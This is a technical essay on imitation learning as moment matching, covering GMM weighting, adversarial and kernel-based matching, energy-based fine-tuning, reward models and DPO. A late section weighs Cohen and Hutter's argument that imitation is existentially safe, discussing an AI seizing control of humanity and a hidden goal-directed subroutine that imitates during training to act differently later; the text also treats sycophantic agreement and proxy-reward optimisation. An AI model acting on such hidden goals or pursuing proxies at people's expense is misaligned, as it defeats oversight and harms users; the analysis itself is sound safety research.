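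A better response to possible measurement error is to state a limit on its size. *Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models* (2018) starts from such a limit and widens the confidence interval to cover the worst bias it allows. For example, if a classifier finds agreement in 5% of 1,000 demonstrator replies, the ordinary 95% interval is 3.6% to 6.4%. If the classifier's rate could be wrong by up to two points in either direction, the interval becomes 1.9% to 8.1%. Collecting more replies would reduce the sampling error but not the allowance for classifier error.

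### When the policy cannot meet every condition

The policy with one adjustable parameter can't match both length and agreement, so W determines how closely it matches each. The table shows the fit under several choices of W.

| Weighting | Long replies | Agreeing replies |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator, for comparison | 70% | 5% |
| All weight on length | 70% | 24% |
| Equal weights | 66.3% | 23.3% |
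| Hansen's most precise weights | 55.7% | 21.1% |
| All weight on agreement | 0% | 10% |

More data wouldn't make these rows agree. *Efficient GMM and Weighting Matrix under Misspecification* (2026) notes that when a model with more conditions than parameters is wrong, changing W changes the parameter being estimated. *GMM under finite-population asymptotics* (2026) makes the same point, and adds that for any given W, small, shrinking model errors shift only the centre of the estimate's distribution, not its spread.

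Hansen's weights were justified as giving the most precise estimate of a θ that satisfies every condition, but no such θ exists here. They favour agreement over length because the demonstrator's agreement rate varies less from sample to sample, and that variation is unrelated to which error would do more harm.

Another approach, described by Kremer and colleagues, reweights the sample so that the conditions hold exactly, and chooses the θ that requires the least reweighting. If we measure the reweighting by its KL divergence from the demonstrator's record, the fitted policy writes long replies 62% of the time and agrees 22% of the time. We no longer have to choose W, but we have to choose a divergence instead.

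Christiano's block-stacking robot, in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, is a more extreme case. In 95% of trials, a human stacks some blocks in about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the human does. Christiano argues that for many natural definitions of imitation, the robot's best strategy is to fail every time. The human never stacks that slowly, so every success by the robot counts as something the human wouldn't do.

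Christiano mentions three definitions: the probability that the robot and human do the same thing, the KL divergence between their behaviours, and the difficulty of telling them apart. The table below gives results for these and some others, assuming the only outcomes are a fast success, a slow success and a collapse.

| Measure of closeness | Robot's best failure rate |
|---|---|
| Probability of the same outcome in a trial | 100% |
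| D(robot‖human) | 100% |
| D(human‖robot) | Infinite at every rate, so no best one |
| Difficulty for an ideal judge of telling them apart | Any rate from 5% to 100% |
| Success rate and slowness, equal weights | 52.5% |
| Success rate and slowness, Hansen's weights | 100% |
| Earth mover's distance | 5% |

Christiano is right about the first definition. If the human and the robot act independently, their outcomes can match only when both fail, which is most likely if the robot always fails. The result for KL divergence depends on its direction. D(robot‖human) is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the human never does, but D(human‖robot) is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot can never stack fast.

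The third definition supports Christiano's conclusion only weakly. Suppose an ideal judge sees one trial and guesses who performed it. A fast success must be the human's and a slow one must be the robot's. The judge is right 97.5% of the time at any robot failure rate from 5% to 100%, so a robot that fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly is as hard to identify as one that always fails. The same tie holds for any number of trials, so always failing is one of the best strategies by this measure, but not the only one.

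The next two rows apply GMM to two averages, the share of trials that succeed and the share that are slow successes. The human's averages are 95% and 0%. With equal weights, the robot compromises by succeeding 47.5% of the time. With Hansen's weights, it fails every time. The human is never slow, so the slow-success feature has zero variance and its weight grows without limit. This is a limiting case, since S has no inverse when a feature has zero variance. Hansen's weights are chosen for statistical precision, but here they give absolute priority to avoiding slow successes.

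The *earth mover's distance* between two distributions is the least total movement of probability that turns one into the other, where each move is weighted by how different the two outcomes are. If slow stacking is closer to fast stacking than a collapse is, the robot minimizes this distance by failing 5% of the time, which is what the engineers want. So Christiano's example applies only to imitation that uses measures that don't reflect which outcomes are good substitutes for one another. Someone has to supply that information, just as someone has to choose the features.

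The example also depends on the human never stacking slowly. If the human did so in 1% of trials and still failed in 5%, the best failure rate under D(robot‖human) would fall to 83%, which is still far too high. Christiano suggests maximising something instead, such as a reward inferred from the human's behaviour or a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended one. A rater would probably accept slow stacking, but the robot would then be optimising the rater's judgement, including any errors in it.

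### Where the comparison with economics fails

Economists care about identification because their parameters have meaning. An investor with a risk aversion of 5 is very different from one with a risk aversion of 53. A neural network's individual parameters have no such meaning. If we swap two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, every output stays the same, so the network fails the identification condition without any effect on its behaviour. Engineers need to know whether behaviour varies among the parameter values that fit, and a test of the parameters alone doesn't distinguish these harmless swaps from a change in how often the model agrees with false claims.

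An economist who finds a range of equally good fits can report the range, but a developer has to release one policy, and its users get whichever value of the free behaviour that policy has. Using the policy may also change the data. Hansen's theory assumes that the process generating the observations is stable over time, but if a chat model often accepts users' false claims, those users may make more of them, or different ones. Statistics from before the release would then describe conversations that no longer occur.

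In other respects engineers have an easier task than economists, who can't rerun the economy. An engineer can sample a policy almost without limit and measure behaviours that nobody thought of during training. If the model's 24% agreement rate were known exactly, the comparison with 1,000 demonstrator replies would give a statistic of 760 instead of 157. The number of demonstrator replies would still limit the comparison, because people have to write them.

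The null hypothesis is also less suited to policies, because any difference from the demonstrator counts as an error, and people don't always want a model to share the demonstrator's faults. A model that agreed with false claims only 1% of the time would score 28 in the same comparison with 1,000 replies on each side, so the test would reject it even though it would mislead fewer users than the demonstrator.

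## Which statistics would have to be matched to leave nothing important free?

A test on a held-out statistic can reveal drift only in behaviours that someone thought to measure. Engineers could instead try to match enough statistics from the start that the behaviours left unconstrained don't matter to anyone.

They wouldn't need to know what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of a few listed features. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, replaced the list with a class F of functions of situations and actions, which only has to contain the true reward r and its negative. Then

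J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ max over f in F of { E_π[Σ f(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_E[Σ f(sₜ, aₜ)] }

J is a policy's expected total reward, π_E is the demonstrator's policy, and E_π and E_E are averages over the learner's and the demonstrator's runs. The left side is the *imitation gap*, the amount by which the learner's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's. The inequality holds because −r is one of the functions on the right. A policy that matches the moments of every function in F therefore has no imitation gap, whichever function in F is the reward.

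In the running example, suppose r subtracts one point each time a reply agrees with a false claim. If F contains only functions of length, a policy can match every moment in F, always agree, and score 0.95 points per reply below the demonstrator. If F also contains agreement, a policy that matches every moment in F has no gap. By the span rule, engineers can match features whose weighted sums include r instead of matching r itself.

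In principle, the policy would have to match the moments of everything anyone might care about, but nobody can list all of those things. Even with the right class of moments, small mismatches can lead to a large gap between the policy and the demonstrator, depending on where training measures them.

### Whose runs the comparison uses

Swamy and colleagues sort imitation methods by the moments they match. Some methods match *reward moments*, which are averages of functions of single steps, such as the share of time a car spends in a ditch. Computing the learner's averages requires running it. Other methods match *action-values*, where the value of an action is the total reward from that step to the end of the run, including the action's later consequences.

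Engineers can compare action-values *off-policy*, in the situations in the demonstrator's records, by checking what the learner would have done there. Behaviour cloning is an off-policy method in this sense. Engineers can also compare action-values *on-policy*, in the situations the learner itself reaches, but then a demonstrator has to be available to say what they would have done in each one.

| Moments matched | What training needs | Worst-case gap, up to a constant |
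|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Runs by the learner | εT |
| Action-values, off-policy | The demonstrator's records only | εT² |
| Action-values, on-policy | Runs by the learner and a demonstrator who answers questions | εHT |

T is the number of steps in a run. ε is the largest mismatch per step that training leaves on any function in the class, once the functions are rescaled to a common range. H is the *recoverability constant*, a limit on how much one wrong action can worsen performance if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

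The extra factor of T in the second row comes from the rescaling. A reward lies between −1 and 1, but an action-value can be as large as T, because one action can affect every later step. A small mismatch on the rescaled function can therefore be a large mismatch in points.

A toy problem that Swamy and colleagues call CLIFF shows the difference. The demonstrator never takes a certain bad action. A learner that takes it at the first step falls off a cliff and loses about a point at every step until the end. Suppose a run has 100 steps and training leaves an average mismatch of ε = 0.001 per step. If training matches reward moments, every step at the bottom adds to the mismatch, so the learner can fall in only about one run in a thousand and loses 0.1 points per run on average. If training uses only the demonstrator's records, actions are compared only at the top of the cliff, and a fall adds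 just one wrong action in 100. The learner can then fall in one run in ten with the same mismatch, and it loses about 10 points per run on average.

In the other toy problem, LOOP, the aim is to stay in one state. A learner can stray into a second state that the demonstrator never visited, and it may keep making mistakes there because the records don't cover it. But it can return in a single step, so H is 1, and a learner that can consult the demonstrator has a gap of order εT. In CLIFF, a learner that falls can't return, so H is as large as T and consulting the demonstrator doesn't improve the worst-case bound.

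Conversations can resemble either problem. Suppose a user defends one false claim for 100 turns and the demonstrator never gives in. A cloned model agrees with the user in 1% of turns when shown the demonstrator's transcripts. In its own conversations, it also agrees in about 1% of turns if it returns to correcting the user after each lapse, but in 37% of turns if it keeps agreeing after the first lapse.

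Behaviour cloning can do better than the T² bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with its usual logarithmic loss, assuming that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses one set of parameters for every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to T. For demonstrators who vary their behaviour, as people writing replies do, they prove that growth with T² is unavoidable in general, though not when mistakes are recoverable.

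Cloning also has trouble when the demonstrator knows something the learner doesn't. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a game with five levers, one of which is correct. The demonstrator knows which one, but the learner gets only noisy feedback after each pull. A cloned learner often pulls a random lever first and then repeats it, succeeding one time in five even after 2,000 pulls.

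This happens because the learner treats its own past actions as if the knowledgeable demonstrator had chosen them. Suppose the demonstrator pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each wrong one 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is right 70% of the time. Each time the learner pulls a lever, it multiplies its odds that this lever is correct, rather than any particular alternative, by 36, while each negative result divides those odds by only 2.3. A learner trained on its own runs doesn't treat its own pulls as evidence, and it finds the correct lever. A chat model that clones well-informed writers might similarly take its own earlier guess as evidence that the guess was right, although the paper's experiments use levers and simulated robots rather than chat.

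Matching reward moments avoids these problems, but the search can be much harder. A game with two choices at each of 20 steps, where every sequence leads somewhere different, has 2²⁰ possible runs, or about a million. Comparing actions one step at a time involves only 40 options. Swamy and colleagues present this as a tradeoff in which the easier search comes with looser guarantees.

### Letting an adversary choose the statistics

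If F is too large to list, a second model can search it. Swamy and colleagues describe training as a game in which the learner picks a policy to minimize the mismatch and a *discriminator* picks the function f that maximizes it. The learner and discriminator compete over the right-hand side of the inequality above. Swamy and colleagues include generative adversarial imitation learning, a widely used method from 2016, among the methods that use this game or a close variant.

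Economists arrived at the same construction from Hansen's method. In some economic models, the average error should be zero in every situation x, which amounts to infinitely many moment conditions. Lewis and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Adversarial Generalized Method of Moments*, let an adversary choose among them:

min over h of max over f of ( E[ρ(z; h) f(x)] )²

h is the fitted model, ρ(z; h) is its error on an observation z, and f is a test function that weights some situations more than others. In each round, the adversary multiplies its weight on each test function by the exponential of a constant times the squared violation, so it concentrates on the conditions the model currently violates most. Meanwhile, the model adjusts to reduce those violations. Lewis and Syrgkanis compare this with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces samples and a discriminator tries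 to distinguish them from real data.

The running example shows how efficient the search can be. The adversary can ask any yes/no question about the four kinds of reply. The starting model differs most from the demonstrator on whether the reply is a long correction (28% against the demonstrator's 66.5%). After an exponential tilt matches that share, the largest remaining difference is in whether the reply agrees with the user.

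| Kind of reply | Demonstrator | Starting model | One statistic matched | Two matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, agrees | 3.5% | 12% | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| Long, corrects | 66.5% | 28% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Short, agrees | 1.5% | 6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Short, corrects | 28.5% | 54% | 25.1% | 28.5% |
| Largest gap on any question | | 38.5 points | 3.4 points | 0.17 points |

Matching the two statistics the adversary chose brings the policy closer to the demonstrator than matching the two the engineers chose earlier, which left agreement at 6.5%. The adversary found the problem with agreement without anyone having to suspect it in advance, but only because it could measure agreement. If it had been able to measure only length, it would have stopped once 70% of replies were long, with agreement at 24%.

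### What a limited adversary misses

Engineers have to limit the adversary, because with a finite record some function will always separate the two samples by chance. Lewis and Syrgkanis restrict it to a smaller class, such as functions that average the error over a small neighbourhood of situations. They then bound the error that could remain in any single situation:

2 λ^(d/(d+1)) (ε/μ)^(1/(d+1))

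In this formula, ε is the largest violation the adversary can still find, μ is the lowest density of data anywhere, λ is how quickly the error can change between neighbouring situations, and d is how many numbers describe a situation. With d = 1, making the rarest situation a hundred times rarer makes the bound ten times as large. With d = 9, halving the bound requires ε to be 1,024 times smaller, and a conversation takes far more than nine numbers to describe.

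A discriminator's size also limits which differences it can detect. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proves that a discriminator with p parameters cannot distinguish a distribution from random draws out of a fixed set of about p/ε² samples from it (ignoring logarithmic factors), where ε is the smallest difference that counts. So a chat model that memorised enough of the demonstrator's replies and repeated them at random would pass the discriminator's test. More data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's capacity.

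*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) reports an experiment with image generators whose results are consistent with this limit. The experimenters trained generators against discriminators of eight sizes and looked for duplicates among the generated images. With the two smallest discriminators, a batch of 400 images had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate. If a generator drew evenly from a fixed set, the set would contain at most about 115,000 images. Diversity grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. The paper describes this as a crude first test, since it varied only one aspect of the discriminator's capacity.

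When a search fails, the measured distance can therefore be small either because the distributions are close or because the discriminator is too weak (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). One remedy is to design the discriminator for the model it will be used on. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) shows that suitable discriminators can in principle keep particular families of generators from missing variety in the data. Engineers who know how a chat model tends to go wrong could similarly give the discriminator features for those faults, but this brings back the need for a list.

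### Features rich enough to fix the whole distribution

Some sets of features are so rich that matching their averages leaves nothing free. Mathematicians describe them with a *kernel*, a function k(y, y′) that measures how similar two behaviours are. Every kernel corresponds to a list of features φ, possibly an infinite one, such that k(y, y′) = φ(y)·φ(y′). The squared distance between the average feature lists of two distributions P and Q is the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), and the kernel alone is enough to calculate it:

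MMD² = E[k(y₁, y₂)] + E[k(y₁′, y₂′)] − 2E[k(y₁, y₁′)]

where y₁ and y₂ are independent draws from P, and y₁′ and y₂′ from Q. The MMD is also the largest difference in averages that an adversary could find among all weighted sums of the features whose weights have a total length of at most 1. So this adversary's best move has a formula, and nobody has to train a discriminator.

*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) calls a kernel *characteristic* if only identical distributions have the same average features under it. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives Gaussian, Laplace and Matérn kernels as examples for behaviours that are lists of numbers. Simpler kernels leave more free. According to *A Deterministic Sampling Method via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Flow with Adaptive Kernel* (2021), a linear kernel can distinguish distributions only by their means, and a second-order polynomial kernel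 only by mean and variance.

A learner that matches only the mean can fail badly. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone whose demonstrator swerved around trees, sometimes left and sometimes right. The mean of these actions is straight ahead, so a learner that matched it flew into a tree. A learner that matched moments measuring whether the drone swerved, in either direction, flew safely through the forest.

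For text, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares several kernels for detecting whether a company that hosts a language model has altered it. One kernel is 1 if two replies are identical and 0 otherwise. It is characteristic, but two long replies are almost never identical, so in a small sample it is almost always 0 and gives little evidence of a difference. Another, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. It is not characteristic, because its averages depend only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose a demonstrator writes "yes, true" and "no, false" equally often, and a model writes "yes, false" and "no, true" equally often. Their Hamming averages are the same, although they never write the same reply.

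The Hamming kernel nevertheless gave the most powerful test. With an average of ten samples per prompt, it detected compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. When the only change was a slight reduction in numerical precision, the test was much weaker and its power grew slowly with more samples, while other tests eventually detected the change every time. So a kernel that can in theory detect every difference may need far more data than one that can detect only the common ones.

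The same problem affects rare behaviour. Suppose one reply in a thousand answers a false claim about medicines. The demonstrator always corrects the claim and the policy always agrees with it, but they otherwise behave identically. With a kernel that checks only whether two replies are of the same kind, MMD² is 0.001² + 0.001², or two millionths. The sampling error in an estimate from N replies on each side is about 1/N, so detecting the difference takes roughly a million replies from each. An engineer who thought to look only at replies about medicines could be confident after ten from each side, which would take about 10,000 replies from each to collect.

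A policy is trained on a finite record of the demonstrator's replies, and the only distribution that matches this record exactly under a characteristic kernel is the record's own. A policy with that distribution would only repeat the recorded replies. To be useful, the policy has to depart from the record, and something other than the matched statistics determines how.

### Energy-based fine-tuning

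Jelassi and colleagues call their feature-matching method energy-based fine-tuning. It uses a language model's own internal activity as the rich feature set. They make a frozen copy of the model, feed it a context c followed by a continuation y, and record the activations at 25%, 50% and 75% of its depth. Joined together, these form φ(c, y). The loss is

L = E_c ‖ E_model[φ(c, ŷ)] − E_data[φ(c, y)] ‖²

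Because the averages have to match in each context, a model can't offset too much agreement in one conversation with too little in another. This removes the freedom that matching only an overall average left for claims about medicines, at least in contexts the training data cover.

There is usually only one real continuation for each context, so nobody can calculate the second average. Jelassi and colleagues replace it with the single continuation they have. This adds a constant to the loss, equal to the variability of real continuations. The constant doesn't affect training, but it means even a perfect model would have a loss above zero.

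For each context, the model writes several eight-token continuations. A continuation earns reward for having features similar to those of the real text and is penalized for being similar to the model's other continuations. Without this penalty, the model could get a high reward by writing the same good continuation every time.

The table compares this with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the coding model was rewarded when its code passed tests, and the translation model was rewarded for overlap with a reference translation. The coding model had 1.5 billion parameters and the translation model had 1 billion. Lower is better for both losses.

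| Measure | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Feature matching | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, most likely answer correct | 48.4% | 48.3% | 54.8% | 53.5% |
| Coding, at least one of 16 answers correct | 71.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Coding, next-token loss | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.207 | 0.774 |
| Coding, feature loss | 0.361 | 0.315 | 0.258 | 0.442 |
| Translation quality (COMET) | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.697 |
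| Translation, next-token loss | 1.870 | 1.782 | 1.670 | 2.454 |
| Translation, feature loss | 0.637 | 0.690 | 0.578 | 0.641 |

Feature matching beat supervised fine-tuning even on next-token loss, which supervised fine-tuning minimises directly. The gap between feature matching and reinforcement learning was smaller. When reinforcement learning started from a fine-tuned model, 52.9% of single sampled coding answers were correct, compared with 51.0% for feature matching.

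The losses under reinforcement learning are more relevant here. Coding accuracy rose by five points while both coding losses became worse than the starting model's, so the model moved away from human-written code in ways that the tests didn't measure. Some changes were easy to see in its translations, which often began well and then ran on into lists of labels for the same sentence in other languages.

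Jelassi and colleagues write that if the features are rich enough, only the true distribution has the lowest loss, and they hypothesize that their features are "close to satisfying" this condition. No practical list of features could satisfy it for every possible distribution. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ continuations of eight tokens, and by the span rule, a finite list of features can determine every distribution over them only if it is nearly that long. The hypothesis therefore has to be about the much smaller range of distributions that a language model would plausibly produce.

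The experiments give that weaker version mixed support. Gains from training on eight tokens persisted in longer continuations, which suggests that the model learned more than how to do well on short ones. But a feature network with random weights did only modestly worse than a trained one, and a network of 7 billion parameters did no better than one of 1.5 billion. On raw code without instructions, feature matching raised accuracy from supervised fine-tuning's 50.4% to 54.8%, although the feature losses were almost equal, at 0.320 and 0.321. So something other than closer feature averages must explain at least that improvement. The experiments covered code and translation. Testing the hypothesis for chat would require measuring behaviours such as agreement with false claims, which none of these scores reflect.

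### Would a near-perfect imitator be safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that sufficiently good imitation makes the worst outcomes unlikely, even if no one lists the features to be matched. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An AI system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person and easy to distinguish from one. An advanced system trained to imitate people will probably imitate them well, so it probably won't do this.

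The argument concerns extinction and doesn't extend to ordinary faults such as agreeing with false claims, because people have those faults and a perfect imitator would too. For extinction, I find it persuasive as a default, because the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that training towards a safe target would produce something so far from that target. Its two main premises are that the training target is human behaviour as a whole and that the learner gets very close to that target.

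A policy trained to match chosen moments does not satisfy the first premise. Those moments are averages, and behaviour that no person would produce can have the same averages as a person's. This undermines two of Cohen and Hutter's replies to their critics.

David Krueger objects that "achieve X optimally" may be a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so a learner may adopt the first and pursue X by extreme means. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all of its data, and that human planning does not resemble taking over the world to guarantee X. Their reply works if the training loss depends on how people achieve X. But if the matched features record only whether X happened and how long it took, an extreme plan and a human one can get the same score.

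Cohen and Hutter also consider a criticism, adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, that a goal-directed subroutine might imitate people during training in order to act differently later. They reply that such a subroutine could do nothing useful in training except approve the output of the part that imitates. "A rock could do that," they write, so training would gradually put its parameters to better use. But once a policy matches the chosen averages, the slope of the matching loss is zero and training stops changing the policy, so it would leave unchanged a subroutine that affected only free behaviours.

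They also argue that the subroutine would have no reason to believe its choices affect the outside world, since it would never have observed them doing so during training. That reply may still hold for a model that only predicts recorded text, but it is weaker for a policy trained in an environment, where its actions have visible consequences. The reward moments with the best guarantee require this kind of training.

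Ordinary next-token training comes much closer to meeting the first premise, and there is a theorem about the second. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider yes/no tests that classify the k tokens following a real passage as written by a person or by the model. If a test d answers "model" more often for the model's text than for real text, by a margin α, then multiplying the probability of each continuation by e^(−αd) and rescaling brings the model closer to the real distribution. This is an exponential tilt with the test as its feature, and it lowers the next-token loss by at least α²/4k per token.

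So if a slightly larger model can't reduce the loss by that much, no such test exists. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising next-token loss at two model sizes produces, with 90% probability, a model that no test below a given size can distinguish from the real text by more than ε. Nobody has to know or choose the tests, so training in effect matches every statistic that a small enough network can compute.

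The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss at each model size, and it requires very high precision. For ε = 0.01 and 100 tokens, the threshold is an improvement of 0.00000025 per token, whereas the coding models that Jelassi and colleagues trained by supervised fine-tuning and by feature matching differed by 0.08. The guarantee also covers only continuations of real passages, so it doesn't rule out conversations in which a model follows its own earlier mistake. And ε limits only the average difference over positions in the text. If one position in a thousand follows a false claim about medicines, a model could respond as no person would at all of those positions, and every test would measure a difference of at most 0.001.

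An attempt to take control would be rarer still, so Cohen and Hutter's argument requires more than a small average difference. It also requires an advanced learner to generalise from ordinary human behaviour and act like a person even in situations that hardly appear in the record. That is plausible for a learner whose only task is to predict people. Cohen and Hutter don't extend the argument to systems that reinforcement learning makes as competent as possible over the long term, and they consider the risk from those much greater.

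## What does preference tuning match, and what does optimisation do with the rest?

Cohen and Hutter's reassurance does not extend to reinforcement learning, which developers use to tune most chat models. Fitting the reward model is moment matching, but the moments describe raters' choices rather than a demonstrator's behaviour. The policy is then trained to maximise the reward model's score, and maximising can affect unmeasured behaviour in a way that matching doesn't.

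### The averages a reward model matches

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(y) = w·f(y). In comparison i, a rater sees replies Aᵢ and Bᵢ to the same prompt. Write dᵢ = f(Aᵢ) − f(Bᵢ) for the difference in their features, and let zᵢ be 1 if the rater chooses Aᵢ and 0 otherwise. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the rater chooses Aᵢ with probability

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·dᵢ))

Developers pick the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, so they maximise Σ [zᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]. Its derivative with respect to w is Σ (zᵢ − pᵢ)dᵢ. At the maximum this is zero, so

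Σ zᵢdᵢ = Σ pᵢdᵢ

Adding Σ f(Bᵢ) to both sides turns the left side into the total features of the replies that raters chose, and the right side into the total the model predicts. Doubling both sides instead, then subtracting Σ dᵢ, shows that the average gap between winners and losers in the data equals the average gap the model predicts. A reward model usually computes its score as a weighted sum of a neural network's last-layer activations, so the condition holds for those activations once training has converged.

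Suppose raters compare long replies with short ones and choose the long one 70% of the time. The fitted weight on length is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The demonstrator in the running example also writes long replies 70% of the time, but this is a coincidence that tuning doesn't aim for. Tilting the starting model by this reward with optimisation strength β raises the share of long replies from 40% to 61% at β = 1 and to 98% at β = 5. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, describes models as trained to match "the average labeler", and partly attributes their long answers to this, since average users prefer longer ones. The reward model matches the raters' average choices, but a policy trained on it can write long replies far more often than raters chose them.

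### Weights that the comparisons leave open

If a feature never differs within a compared pair, its entry in every dᵢ is zero. Its weight then has no effect on the predictions, so any weight fits the choices equally well.

Suppose every pair in the example consists of either two agreeing replies or two corrections. The raters' choices then determine the reward model's weight on length but not its weight on agreement. At β = 1, the tuned model agrees with 4% of false claims if the agreement weight is −2, 22% if it is 0 and 68% if it is 2. Reward models with these three weights predict the raters' choices equally well, on the training pairs and on any new pairs collected the same way.

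The value of a weight that the data leave undetermined depends on the training procedure. Gradient descent on fixed features leaves the weight at its initial value, because the slope in that direction is always zero, while a penalty on large weights pulls it to zero. Even with a weight of zero, agreement still rises from 18% to 22% along with length.

Combinations of features can be undetermined too. If the longer reply in every pair also has headings and the shorter one never does, the choices fix only the sum of the two weights. The reward model could then put all the weight on headings, and a policy could get a high reward with short replies full of headings. An undetermined weight is harmless if its feature depends only on the prompt, such as the prompt's topic, because the feature is the same for every possible reply and so cancels out of the policy as well as the comparisons.

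Pairs that differ in the relevant way may be scarce even if nobody excludes them. If a model agrees with a particular false claim 1% of the time, only 2% of pairs of independent replies to it will contain one that agrees and one that doesn't. With 20 such pairs and raters about evenly split, the standard error of the agreement weight is about 0.45. At β = 1, an error of two standard errors would multiply or divide the odds of agreement by about 2.4. Even a dataset of 100,000 comparisons can therefore provide very little information about a behaviour if few of its pairs differ in that behaviour.

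Unanimous raters cause the opposite problem. If they choose the correction in every mixed pair, the condition requires the model to predict corrections with certainty, which is impossible with any finite weight. The weight keeps growing as long as training continues, so its final size depends on when training stops.

### Losses that fix only a margin

For a winning reply W and a losing reply L, direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the loss

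−ln σ( (1/β) [ln(π(W)/π₀(W)) − ln(π(L)/π₀(L))] ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

The preference-tuning loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of π(W) to π(L). Yuan, Zeng and colleagues pointed out in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) that this specifies the margin between the two replies but not the probability of either.

The running example shows how much this leaves open if we treat each kind of reply as a single reply. Raters compare the long correction with the long agreement and prefer the correction. The last three columns of the table all have the same loss because they all double the ratio between these two replies, from 2.33 to 4.67.

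| Reply | Starting model | Winner up, loser down | Both down | Both up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, corrects (winner) | 28% | 42% | 14% | 70% |
| Long, agrees (loser) | 12% | 9% | 3% | 15% |
| Short replies, never compared | 60% | 49% | 83% | 15% |

In the fourth column, most of the probability has moved to replies that no rater compared with anything. In the last column, the model produces the rejected reply more often than before training. If the comparisons linked every reply to every other, the ratios would determine all the probabilities, because the probabilities add up to 1, but real datasets link only a tiny fraction of possible replies.

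Yuan and colleagues explain which case occurs by looking at a single training step. Write g_W for the gradient of the winner's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and g_L for the loser's. One step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

winner: C(‖g_W‖² − g_W·g_L), loser: C(g_W·g_L − ‖g_L‖²)

where C is a positive number. If the gradients are perpendicular, the winner rises and the loser falls. But two replies to the same prompt often share many words, and then raising one tends to raise the other. With ‖g_W‖² = 1, ‖g_L‖² = 4 and an overlap of 1.5, the winner's log-probability falls by 0.5C and the loser's by 2.5C. The margin grows, as the loss requires, while both replies become rarer. Yuan and colleagues often found that the loser had the larger gradient, which produces this pattern. On a dataset of summaries, they observed both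 probabilities falling in some training runs and both rising in others.

A drop in the winning reply's probability matters most when developers want the model to produce that reply, such as a correct solution to a maths problem, while a rise in the losing reply's probability matters most when that reply is unsafe. Several methods add a term to help keep the winning reply's probability up. Yuan and colleagues proposed two other remedies, normalising the gradients and training only on selected tokens.

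DPO has remained widely used since then. Lambert notes that the developers of three open model families, Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, reported broad gains from it, in maths and coding as well as chat. Olmo 3's developers also released a version of the model that scored better on maths, coding and reasoning instead of the ones that did best on chat benchmarks. That choice constrained behaviour the margin loss had left open, but only where their benchmarks measured it.

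### Matching a score and maximising it

Reward maximisation with a KL penalty is a kind of matching. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that its target is the starting model exponentially tilted by reward. Of all policies with the same average score, this one is closest to the starting model. Tuning therefore matches one statistic, the average score. The penalty weight β sets the target for that score, and the demonstrations don't show what it should be.

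As β grows, the target rises towards the highest score any policy can reach. If the reward is 1 for a long reply and 0 for a short one, the tilt approaches a policy that always writes long replies and agrees with 30% of false claims, the same rate as in the starting model's long replies. Without the penalty, every policy that always writes long replies is optimal, however often it agrees with false claims. So maximising an incomplete reward doesn't by itself drive the other behaviours to extremes, but it does when they compete with the rewarded ones for something scarce.

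Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this competition in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Each state of the world s has L attributes that the designer values, and the designer's utility U is continuous and increases with each of them. A resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible, and C increases with every attribute, so having more of any attribute uses up resources. Each attribute has a lower bound. The designer gives a robot a proxy for U that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and the robot eventually maximises this proxy.

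Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles at a state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes, and score higher.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

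Now suppose the system only has to match a demonstrator who achieves 5 of revenue and 5 of engagement. It could still let diversity and well-being fall to zero, but it would gain nothing by doing so. This advantage of matching depends on the learner being about as efficient as the demonstrator. If the squares could add up to only 50, reaching 5 on both revenue and engagement would leave nothing for the other two.

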